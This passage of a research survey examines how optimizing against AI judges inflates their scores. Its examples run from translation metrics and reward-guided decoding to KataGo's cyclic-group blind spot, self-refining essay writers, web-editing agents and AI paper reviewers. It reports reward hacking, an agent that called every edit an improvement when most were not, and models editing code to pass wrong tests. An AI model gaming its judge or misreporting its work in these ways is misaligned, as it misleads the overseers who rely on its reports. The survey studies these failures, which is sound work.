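Related metrics were affected as well. When BLEURT did the steering, COMET's scores again rose too much for what chrF showed, though by less. In that case COMET's average from English to Chinese actually dipped, from 87.22 to 87.06, so a reader of the averages would have seen no inflation. The distortion showed only in the relation between the two scores. (Pombal and colleagues' correction, MINTADJUST, uses such relations to estimate what the steering metric would have given an unsteered translation.)

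More recent work finds the same pattern across other forms of MBR. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested five metrics and three variants of the method on a small translation model. Standard MBR using COMET raised COMET scores by 8.0 points but lowered BLEU by 0.5. With the number of candidates fixed at 256, increasing how many served as references from 4 to 256 generally improved the other metrics' scores too, as one would expect if extra references mainly reduce noise in the averages, whereas extra candidates give the metric more to select from.

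Their remedy treats the scores as a noisy grid, with candidates as rows and references as columns. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to break the grid into patterns, and keeps only the strongest ones before averaging. This improved scores on a range of other metrics, but the evidence includes no human ratings. The method should help with erratic scores, but it would probably not correct for a flaw that the metric overrates against every reference, because that overrating is itself a strong pattern.

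### What this does to public rankings

WMT, the annual machine translation conference, runs a competition that ranks systems. Before the 2025 human evaluation results were ready, the organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic scores might favour systems that used reranking or MBR.

The largest discrepancy between automatic and human rankings was for Shy-hunyuan-MT. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that it came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human raters placed it lower in most pairs, and between eighth and twelfth for English to Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues suggest a possible cause: the system's training rewards came from a version of XCOMET and a prompted language model, and the automatic ranking used close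 relatives of both. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system, and tied for the top places in Italian and Korean. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects similar cases, in which MetricX's failures lead to reward hacking when it supplies the training reward.

The Egyptian Arabic results show how widely automatic rankings can differ from human judgment. The automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Systems translating into Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead, an error that quality-estimation metrics would probably fail to detect.

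The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would rate, about 18 per language pair, because too many teams had entered to rate them all. Human raters might never have seen the output of a good system that the metrics underrated.

### Why filtering training data does less damage

To test filtering, Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked the examples either at random or by taking those a given metric scored highest.

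Here filtering mostly raised scores across the metrics. From English to Chinese, filtering with CometKiwi raised the CometKiwi score from 67.8 to 73.0, but it also raised chrF from 24.4 to 26.6, BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2, and every other metric. Bias appeared mainly in comparisons between filters, because each metric gave its highest score to the model whose filter used that metric. The evaluation could therefore show that filtering beat random choice, but not which filter was best.

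A likely reason for the milder effect is that filtering steers outputs only indirectly. The metric isn't used to choose among versions of a new translation, so there is no chance to select one it overrates. Gentler selection can't explain the difference, because filtering kept 80,000 of 10 million examples, fewer than 1 in 100, while MBR in the same study kept 1 candidate in 20. No human raters checked the filtered models, so the size of the real gain is unknown.

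### Language models as the judge

Prompted and specially trained language models are replacing older metrics, and using them to pick outputs raises the scores they later give in the same way. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a language model built for evaluation, as the metric for MBR in Chinese-to-English translation. The average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

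Language models seem to be better than older metrics at choosing. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had judges compare eight translations two at a time, in both orders, and picked the one with the most wins. They tested this on translations that people had already rated. A random pick would find the best of eight 12.5% of the time, and the older metrics were close to that. Gemini 3.5 Flash found it 20% of the time from English to Chinese and 36% from English to Russian. Some of the remaining error comes from the ratings. Kocmi and colleagues, who provided the data, report that the correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian.

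For their competition entry, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each write eight candidates. Gemini 3.5 Flash then chose the best from each set and helped decide between the two winners, one of which was its own. Their test of the judge didn't cover comparisons between its own output and another model's, which is a concern given the results in *FiRE* (2026). *FiRE* had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B compare translations, including some by slightly earlier versions of themselves. Both strongly favoured their own family's translations from English and Russian into Chinese, more than human preferences warranted.

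One precaution is to use one judge to steer the outputs and another to score them. *MITRA-Swarm* (Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues, 2026) did this in a system for translating classical Sanskrit. A Gemma model chose among drafts and decided which to revise, and GPT-4o-mini, from a different company, scored the finished translations. Across 12 versions of the system, the Gemma judge's scores were 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-preference, since Gemma models also wrote the translations, but a more lenient judge would also have given higher scores. The variation in the gap, almost 5 points across versions, is more informative. GPT-4o-mini scored the complete system 0.63 points above the simplest one.

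## What happens when the judge guides generation step by step?

When a judge guides generation step by step, its mistakes can prevent the policy from ever writing a good output. A judge that only picks among finished outputs can choose badly, but it doesn't affect what the policy writes.

### Scoring text that isn't finished

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. In reward-guided decoding, before choosing a token, the system multiplies each probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The judge gives the score, and the constant β sets how much it counts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, call 1/β the reward strength. If one token scores 3 points more than another, a strength of 1 multiplies its probability relative to the other's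 by e³, or about 20, and a strength of 2 multiplies it by about 400.

For whole answers, the rule gives the highest possible average score after subtracting a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original policy. To get the same result token by token, the system would need to compute how well the answer will eventually score if it continues with each possible token. There are far too many continuations to do this exactly, so practical methods approximate it.

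One method, ARGS, takes the most likely next tokens, adds an end marker after each, and has the reward model score the text as if it were complete. Reward models learn from complete responses, but with ten candidates per token, a 128-token answer needs 1,280 scores, nearly all of them for incomplete text.

Another method, controlled decoding, trains a second network to predict the score of a finished answer from a partial one. This network does train on partial text, but it learns from answers that the unguided policy completed, and its prediction errors add to the judge's own. When Wang and colleagues used the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it lowered the average score from one reward model and raised the score from another by at most 0.06, even though the guidance was meant to raise these scores.

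### How one early mistake removes every good answer

Suppose a model has to find the chance of getting at least one six in two throws of a die, which is 11/36. It starts 60% of its answers by working out the chance of getting no six, and 70% of those answers are correct. It starts the other 40% by adding 1/6 and 1/6, and those are always wrong. Without guidance, its accuracy is 42%.

The judge in this example scores finished answers perfectly, but it gives the sound opening a 1 and the bad one a 4, perhaps because the bad one looks closer to a result. At a reward strength of 1, the sound opening's probability falls from 60% to 7%, and accuracy falls to 5%. At a strength of 2, accuracy is 0.3%. If the system always takes the option with the greatest weight, accuracy is zero.

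The judge's ability to score finished answers well can't fix this, because hardly any correct answers remain. If the same judge chose among 16 complete, unguided answers instead, it would return a correct one more than 99.9% of the time.

### What happens when the reward has a limit

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of reward strength by running ARGS with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on prompts from a public dataset of assistant conversations. They tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and had GPT-4 compare 300 guided answers with unguided ones. At 0.5 they saw no reward hacking. At higher strengths the reward model's average score went up, but GPT-4 preferred the unguided answer in more than 60% of comparisons.

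GPT-4 is also a learned judge, but it had no part in the steering. A developer who looked only at the reward model's scores would have picked a steering strength that made the answers worse, as judged by GPT-4.

Reward hacking differs from what Wang and colleagues call over-steering, where the guidance pushes the text so far from the policy's normal output that it degenerates and the reward model's score drops. Developers can use that score to spot over-steering but not reward hacking.

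Capping the score each token could receive at either 5 or 2 reduced the reward model's scores and improved the win-or-tie rate at the higher strengths. With the cap at 2, no reward hacking appeared at any strength tested.

If every score lies between 0 and B, the judge can change the relative probability of two tokens by a factor of at most exp(B/β). Wang and colleagues prove a related result for whole answers, where the KL divergence from the original policy grows at most in proportion to B/β. In the dice example, a limit of 2 changes the scores from 1 and 4 to 1 and 2. At a strength of 1, the sound opening then has a probability of 36%, and accuracy is 25% instead of 5%. That is still worse than no guidance, because the limit reduces the effect of the judge's mistake without correcting it.

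A limit also discards information, because every score above it is treated the same. In one test of controlled decoding, the average reward was 2.95 without guidance, 3.10 with guidance, and 2.96 with guidance and a limit. The limit removed nearly all of the gain, at least as the reward model measures it.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the best reward within the limits. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the developer first commits to a reward and the policy then adapts to it. The best reward gives B to answers above a threshold and 0 to those below it. For each prompt, the threshold is the average quality that the policy reaches under that same reward. In practice they use a smooth version of this step function. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting answers won or tied 59% to 75% of comparisons with ordinary guided decoding, depending on the model, dataset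 and method.

The proof assumes that the original reward model measures what users want. If that model mistakenly scores a bad answer above the threshold, the method gives it the same full reward as a good one. Some of the improvement carries over to other reward models. But two of the reward models in these tests ranked the same response highest out of ten only 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It is therefore hard to say which of them a user should trust.

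### Beam search and the solutions it throws away

In step-level beam search, the judge scores partial solutions after each step instead of each token. Suppose the search keeps eight partial solutions at a time. The policy first writes 64 opening steps, and the search keeps the eight that the judge scores highest. The policy then writes eight next steps for each of these, and the search again keeps the best eight of 64. This continues until there are eight complete solutions. The search never returns to a partial solution it has dropped.

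*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this method with repeated sampling, where the policy writes many solutions without a judge. It tested two language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems in five levels of difficulty). Two kinds of judge guided the search. An outcome value model estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer, and a process reward model predicts whether each step is correct.

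The study measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution has the right answer. Solutions were checked against an answer key rather than by the judge that guided them. The results therefore show how often guided search ends without a correct solution, but not how much a judge would overrate the solutions that remain. Coverage still matters to users, because they can't receive a correct solution if the search produces none.

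With one finished solution per problem, search clearly beat repeated sampling. On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led by over 20 percentage points with both language models. By 16 solutions, repeated sampling had overtaken it, and at 32, search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with fewer solutions and built a larger lead. The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points.

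| MATH problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search did worse even though it had more candidates to choose from. The comparison matches the number of finished solutions, but search generated eight partial solutions for every one it kept.

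A simple calculation shows how guided search can start ahead of independent sampling and end up well behind. Suppose a policy solves each problem of a certain kind on 5% of its attempts. One attempt per problem then covers 5% of the problems, and 32 independent attempts cover 81%. Now suppose that guided search solves every problem except the 40% on which the judge discards all the good openings. Its first solution covers 60%, but further solutions add nothing because they grow from the same bad openings. In practice, keeping more partial solutions makes the judge less likely to discard every good one. Yu and colleagues found that this helped, but even with 16 kept, a large gap remained between the judge's choices and perfect ones.

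To find out where searches guided by outcome value models went wrong, they examined every selection, in which the judge kept eight of 64 partial solutions. They had the policy complete each partial solution several times, and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. Some searches failed because the policy produced no valid continuation at some step. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems, valid partial solutions were available but the judge kept none of them. These figures are approximate, because a poor partial solution can reach the right answer by luck, and a good one can fail to reach it in only a few attempts.

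When Yu and colleagues increased the number of opening steps the judge could choose from to as many as 256, more problems had at least one valid opening, but the judge's success at keeping one levelled off or even fell. Most of the failed selections occurred where valid candidates were rare. Valid candidates are rarest on hard problems, where guidance would be most useful.

Soft best-of-N, which selects less sharply, made valid partial solutions more likely to survive. It raised the success rate of selections by about 11 points at the highest randomness tested, on the two sets of MATH problems from a level missing from training.

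In another test, the policy completed each partial solution once, and the same judge scored the complete version. Selecting by this score alone generally worked better than combining it with the score for the partial solution. The judge was apparently more reliable on complete solutions, as the dice example assumes, even though its training was meant to prepare it for partial ones.

### How far the results apply to other models

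Both language models in the study are small and old by today's standards, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger judges or more training data would help. The process reward model's results may be especially pessimistic, because its public training data were noisy and some steps had no labels. The size of the losses probably doesn't apply to current systems, but the same mechanism could operate wherever a judge makes early decisions that the search can't undo.

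*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports more mixed results from a newer test, which compared several kinds of guidance on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The test paired an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a strong reward model, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a weaker one.

With the larger pair, ARGS raised accuracy from 44.1% to 51.4%, almost as much as best-of-64, which reached 52.5%. With the smaller pair, ARGS lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3%, while best-of-64 raised it to 44.2%. So the weaker judge still helped choose among complete answers, even though its token-by-token guidance lowered accuracy. This fits the idea that unfinished text is harder to judge, but ARGS also helped the smaller model on an easier set of questions.

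Lin and Zhang's own method intervenes less often, only when the policy is very uncertain about the next token. It then inserts a token that should raise the reward, which it finds using the reward model's gradient. The gradient indicates how small changes to the text would affect the score. The policy then writes until the next uncertain point. The system tries a few versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward.

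On MMLU-Pro, this method reached 54.0% accuracy with the larger pair, and accuracy kept improving as the number of versions per segment rose from one to eight. With best-of-N, as N rose from 2 to 48, accuracy followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling while the reward kept climbing. Guiding generation is therefore not always more fragile than selecting among finished outputs.

Most of the gain in accuracy can't come from the gradient. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and kept the best of a few ordinary continuations for each segment, accuracy was still 52.9%. They attribute the method's resistance to reward hacking partly to choosing among so few candidates. We don't know whether that resistance would hold with 48 candidates per segment.

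### Go, where the search also trains the judge

The judges discussed so far stayed frozen while they guided generation. In the strongest Go programs, the judge also learns from data produced by the search it guides.

KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, has a neural network with two main outputs. The policy head proposes moves, and the value head, which is the judge, estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Before each move, KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations. The search mostly explores moves that the policy head rates as likely and the value head rates as promising. Unlike beam search, it can return to a line it passed over earlier.

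KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the policy head to match the moves that the search favored, and the value head to predict who won. The value head affects which moves the search picks, and therefore which positions it is later trained on. The rules of Go determine the winner, so the value head can't turn a loss into a win by overrating a position. This is a far better check on the judge than most language models have, and it helped make KataGo much stronger than any human.

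Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that KataGo still had a blind spot. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary, which loses to amateurs, won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move. A visit is roughly one pass through the search tree, and at that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

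In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the attack begins when the adversary places a group of stones that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's stones then form a ring, called a cyclic group, which the adversary surrounds from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its value head typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help.

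True game results did not correct this because self-play rarely produced such positions. KataGo's developers later started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions they had set up with this attack in progress, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Since such a small share of games changed the program's play that much, these positions had probably been even rarer before.

Self-play results also have a subtler weakness, which is that both players are copies of the same program and both overrate the ring. If neither tries to capture it, the ring survives, and the result appears to confirm that it was safe. The training label correctly records who won KataGo's game but is misleading about the position. A value head can therefore predict the results of its own games very well and still be wrong about positions that those games never test.

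More search helped less than one might expect, because the search uses the same value head to evaluate the positions it reaches. With 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each. The table includes their results and the earlier ones. Every attack in the table exploits a cyclic group.

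| KataGo version or defense | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| No defense, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Practice positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
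| Vision transformer in place of the usual network | 65,536 | 78% |

The percentages depend on both the defense and how long each adversary trained, so the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, concludes that attacks became harder to carry out but the defense remained incomplete.

The first defense continued the developers' use of practice positions, which had grown to a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. These positions stopped the original adversary, but new adversaries found rings of other shapes and sizes. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the rings with about the same effort. KataGo evidently learned the examples in its training but not the general rule.

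One adversary found another blind spot, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, though its success fell faster with more search than the ring attacks' did.

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary, and it kept beating the earlier ones. After nine rounds, a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo still won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defense made this attack much harder. But the ninth adversary in the main sequence, which was trained for longer,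 won 42% even at 65,536 visits.

The third defense tested an explanation from KataGo's developer. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighboring points on the board. Such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a design that doesn't rely on combining neighboring points. It reached roughly the level of the best human players but had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

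The convolutional design is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likely one. A program that plays only against itself shares its opponent's strengths and misconceptions, so it is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might produce such positions without anyone designing an attack first. They also suggest ways to find attacks with less computing power, because in their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

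## What happens when an agent revises its work until its judge approves?

A judge's comments on a draft show the model what the judge rewards. The model can use them to improve the work, to get a higher score, or both. Its weights don't change, because the comments are only added to the text it reads before writing the next draft.

In the simplest version, self-refinement, one model is both agent and judge. It writes a draft, uses a different prompt to score the draft and list its weaknesses, and then revises. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the judge approves.

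### What the comments give away

Selection can favor an overrated output only if one turns up by chance. If the judge's feedback instead calls for more of a quality the judge overrates, the model can add it in the next draft. Raising a judge's score this way without improving the work is called in-context reward hacking.

Stopping at approval also lets inadequate work pass by chance, even if the agent exploits nothing. Suppose that random noise leads a judge to pass an inadequate draft 20% of the time. An agent that submits a first draft and up to three useless revisions will get approval 59% of the time.

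*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested agents that score their own research papers and revise them up to three times if the score is below a threshold. When the agent Claude Code revised its writing, the score rose in 43% of rounds and fell in 23%, with an average change of zero. Two other agents gained about 1.5 points on average.

A lenient judge can also end the loop too early. *ATLAS* (2026) found that on most questions the judge accepted the first draft, so self-refinement stopped before the model had revised anything.

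### Essays that improved only for their judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) provided early controlled evidence. One model acted as both author and judge, and revised each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. Both roles used the same scoring guide, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style.

Human raters with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same guide. Three people rated each version. No rater saw more than one version from the same series of revisions, or the conversation that had produced it.

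When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, its scores for the originals were similar to those of human raters. Its scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising.

A second copy of the judge scored each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human scores. So the inflation came from judging within the conversation, not from a fixed error in how GPT-3.5 rates essays.

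Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. They attribute this to shared history, which they say leads both roles to misread the scoring guide in the same way. However, with only 23 essays per condition, the study could have missed a real gap.

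One of the GPT-3.5 essays is about a student who leads a school choral speaking team. The judge's feedback was to add more reflection on how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. In the next draft, GPT-3.5 reworded the opening and added two sentences at the end, including "It has since influenced my leadership style". The judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9 and the style, detail and originality scores by one point each. GPT-3.5 then returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered the depth score to 8 and the detail score to 7.

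GPT-4 showed less of this. Its scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. Both models are old now, and two are too few to establish that stronger models are safer.

### An agent that counted every change as progress

Longer-running agents often decide for themselves whether a change has helped. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to get more signups. A simulator counted how many of a fixed group of artificial visitors signed up, based on features such as page size and the number of steps. The agent had no access to the simulator.

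After each edit, one of three gates decided whether to keep or undo it. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the files, the edits and its own earlier verdicts. It was told to reject changes by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce signups. The third kept a change only if the simulator's count rose. Each gate handled 18 changes, in three runs of six. The site started with an average of 33 signups.

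| Gate | Changes kept | Kept changes that didn't help | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 18 | 10 | 95 | 77 |
| Stronger model as judge | 9 | 4 | 100 | 87 |
| Simulator | 8 | 0, by definition | 113 | 113 |

The agent described all 54 changes as improvements, but 56% of them did not increase signups. In one run, its first three edits raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise, an email box and a named testimonial, and described these as improvements too, but signups fell to 91.

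The judge rejected more of the bad changes, but also three of the eight good ones. It approved a restyled page header with a list of benefits, which reduced signups by 23.

This is a self-confirming loop, but there is no sign that the agent learned to please the judge. Under every gate, 56% of changes were unhelpful. The judge couldn't predict from the files how visitors would respond. In a second task, success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as having a form and between 40 and 80 words of text. There, the same judge approved no unhelpful changes, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report were unhelpful.

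The simulator helped mainly by selecting which changes to keep. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether the simulator had accepted a change, and not the signup count, the site still ended with an average of 110 signups.

This was a small pilot with one agent model and an artificial audience. Park and Choi also changed their definition of a false success after drafting their plan. The draft counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition none of the gates made an error. The broader definition, which includes harmful changes, makes more sense. Another limitation is that the simulator rewarded removing email verification, which a real business might well reject, as the judge did, because it would let in unverified signups.

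*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* argues that the quality of its evaluator limits how much a self-improving loop can improve. That seems too strong, because the agent more than doubled signups with a gate that never rejected anything. The agent's early ideas were good enough to work without a useful judge, but the gate couldn't protect those gains later.

### When the agent revises its own instructions

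Some systems revise the prompt that an agent follows, so whatever the judge scores highly carries over to later tasks. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares this with changing weights and selecting outputs, and argues that none of the three is always the most vulnerable to a judge's errors. Which one is most vulnerable depends partly on where the errors lie.

Wahi's field report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes systems for contract review and code assessment that use one model to rewrite an agent's instructions and keep the rewrites that score well. In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The rewriting model added a fixed opening full of those terms to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent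 was no more precise at finding problems in contracts.

The same thing can happen when developers tune the judge. One judge's scores for code quality exactly matched human scores on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. If the 15 are part of the 54, as they appear to be, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. But people had labeled only the 15, and a model tuned to imitate them had labeled the rest. The 51.9% figure therefore mostly measures agreement between two models.

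Wahi now has a separate model review each proposed rewrite. After a rejection, the rewriting model gets up to three attempts and retains the earlier objections. According to the report, a rewrite that passes on the third attempt may be better, or only more likely to satisfy the reviewer. Six approved rewrites lowered the measured pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught these by rerunning the agent on its test cases. These observations come from production systems with mostly small test sets, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

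### AI reviewers of AI-written research

Automated research systems often use a language model to review the papers they write. In *AppliedScientist*, the reviewer sees only the current version of a paper, which should prevent the kind of inflation that a shared conversation caused in the essays. But the writing agent still has access to every past review, so it can learn what the reviewer rates highly.

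The system revised 30 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The guiding reviewer's average score rose by 1.16 points, from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. Stanford Reviewer, an AI reviewer that gave no advice, recorded a rise of 0.65 points, which is evidence that the gains don't only reflect the guiding reviewer's preferences. But choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates both figures, and the two reviewers may miss the same flaws. The paper concludes that quality improved, but this is an inference because no human reviewers scored the revised papers.

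Some real improvement is plausible. The agent could run new experiments as well as rewrite text, and it resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea. If the agent had only learned to persuade the reviewer, complaints about novelty should have become less common too.

*HLER* (2026) reports a similar pattern for economics papers, whose average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 over the revisions. Clarity rose by 2.1 points and novelty by 0.3. The only evidence of improvement is the score from the reviewer that guided the revisions. The gain in clarity is hard to interpret because *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that a single automated rewrite of a paper's text tends to raise AI reviewers' scores.

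In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) submitted to a conference workshop three papers by The AI Scientist, a system that produces whole papers from idea to manuscript. The human reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored above the average acceptance threshold, at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The researchers had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so we can't judge the quality of a typical paper from one success in three.

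Their broader claim, that papers improve with newer models and more computing power, rests on the system's own automated reviewer. The reviewer's overall accuracy at predicting conference decisions was similar to that of human reviewers, but it made different mistakes. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier study. The trend may be real, but such a reviewer could easily accept a growing number of convincing but weak papers.

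AI reviewers also use the scoring scale differently from people and from one another. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), people gave a set of ICLR papers an average score of 4.3, while three language models gave averages between 6.8 and 7.9. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that at Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written papers, GPT-5 gave an average of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a simulation in which AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones.

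A reviewer whose scores are unreliable can still give good advice. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged GPT-5.2's reviews to be at least as good as the best human review for 48.6% of papers. They also found that AI reviewers made more factual errors.

### Feedback from tests and facts

The case for revision is strongest when the feedback comes from running or checking the work. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a model can revise against it repeatedly without getting an invalid proof accepted. Ding and colleagues give another example, FunSearch, which made mathematical advances by running programs that a language model proposed and keeping those that performed well. But among nine fully closed-loop research systems in their survey, they found only one with an externally validated check inside the loop, and it predates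 language-model agents.

Executable feedback also depends on correct tests. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases for programming tasks and found that even recent models often changed their code to pass the tests.

### Does the feedback help, or just the extra work?

A second draft may be better simply because the model had more time. To separate that effect from the effect of comments, *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) compared revision with and without comments. Seven models wrote projects and graded them, in every pairing of writer and grader. Each project involved downloading and analyzing data, then writing a paper. After two revisions, the average score from the grader that gave the comments had risen from 59% to 76%.

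Alexander then had the writers revise the same first drafts with the same extra time but no feedback. The six models other than the writer did the grading for these comparisons. The average rose from 58% to 65% without feedback and to 73% with it. In most runs, one of those six had also given the feedback, so the grading wasn't fully independent.

Most of the advantage came from one writer, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often invented its data. Any project with invented data received zero. Haiku's average score was 45% with feedback and 8% without, because the graders pointed out the invented data. For the other six writers, feedback raised the average only from 74% to 78%.

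Whether a project runs doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. Before revision, 73% of projects ran from beginning to end. After revision, 79% ran with feedback and 80% ran without it. Revision with feedback fixed more broken projects but also broke more working ones, usually when the writer ran out of time or tool calls partway through a change.

About half of the score changes in the final round were no larger than the differences between a grader's repeated scores of the same project. Alexander also planted errors in copies of one finished project. Six of the seven graders gave zero to the copy with invented data, but Haiku gave it 100%. Replacing the project's main finding with a wrong one lowered its average score only from 95% to 92%.

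## What happens when a separate AI judge supplies the training reward?

When a weak judge supplies the training reward, the policy improves at first, then gets increasing credit for things it hasn't done. A stronger judge prevents most of this undeserved credit, but the policy's answers can still get worse if the scoring guide rewards the wrong things.

### From general principles to a rubric for every question

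Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) grew out of Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 for training harmless assistants without human labels of harmfulness. The policy wrote two responses to a prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle from a short written list, the constitution. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, then kept it frozen during reinforcement learning.

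Constitutional AI used the same principles for every prompt. As Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, newer methods give each prompt its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer, and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Training then repeats these steps:

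1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, often 16.
2. The judge reads each response and marks every criterion as met or unmet.
3. A program adds up the weights of the met criteria and divides by the total weight, which gives the reward.
4. The training algorithm, usually GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
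5. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a rubric has criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a response meets only the ones worth 5 and 2. Its reward should be 0.7, but if the judge wrongly credits the criterion worth 3 as well, the reward is 1. As with selection, a false credit that all 16 responses share has no effect, because step 4 removes it.

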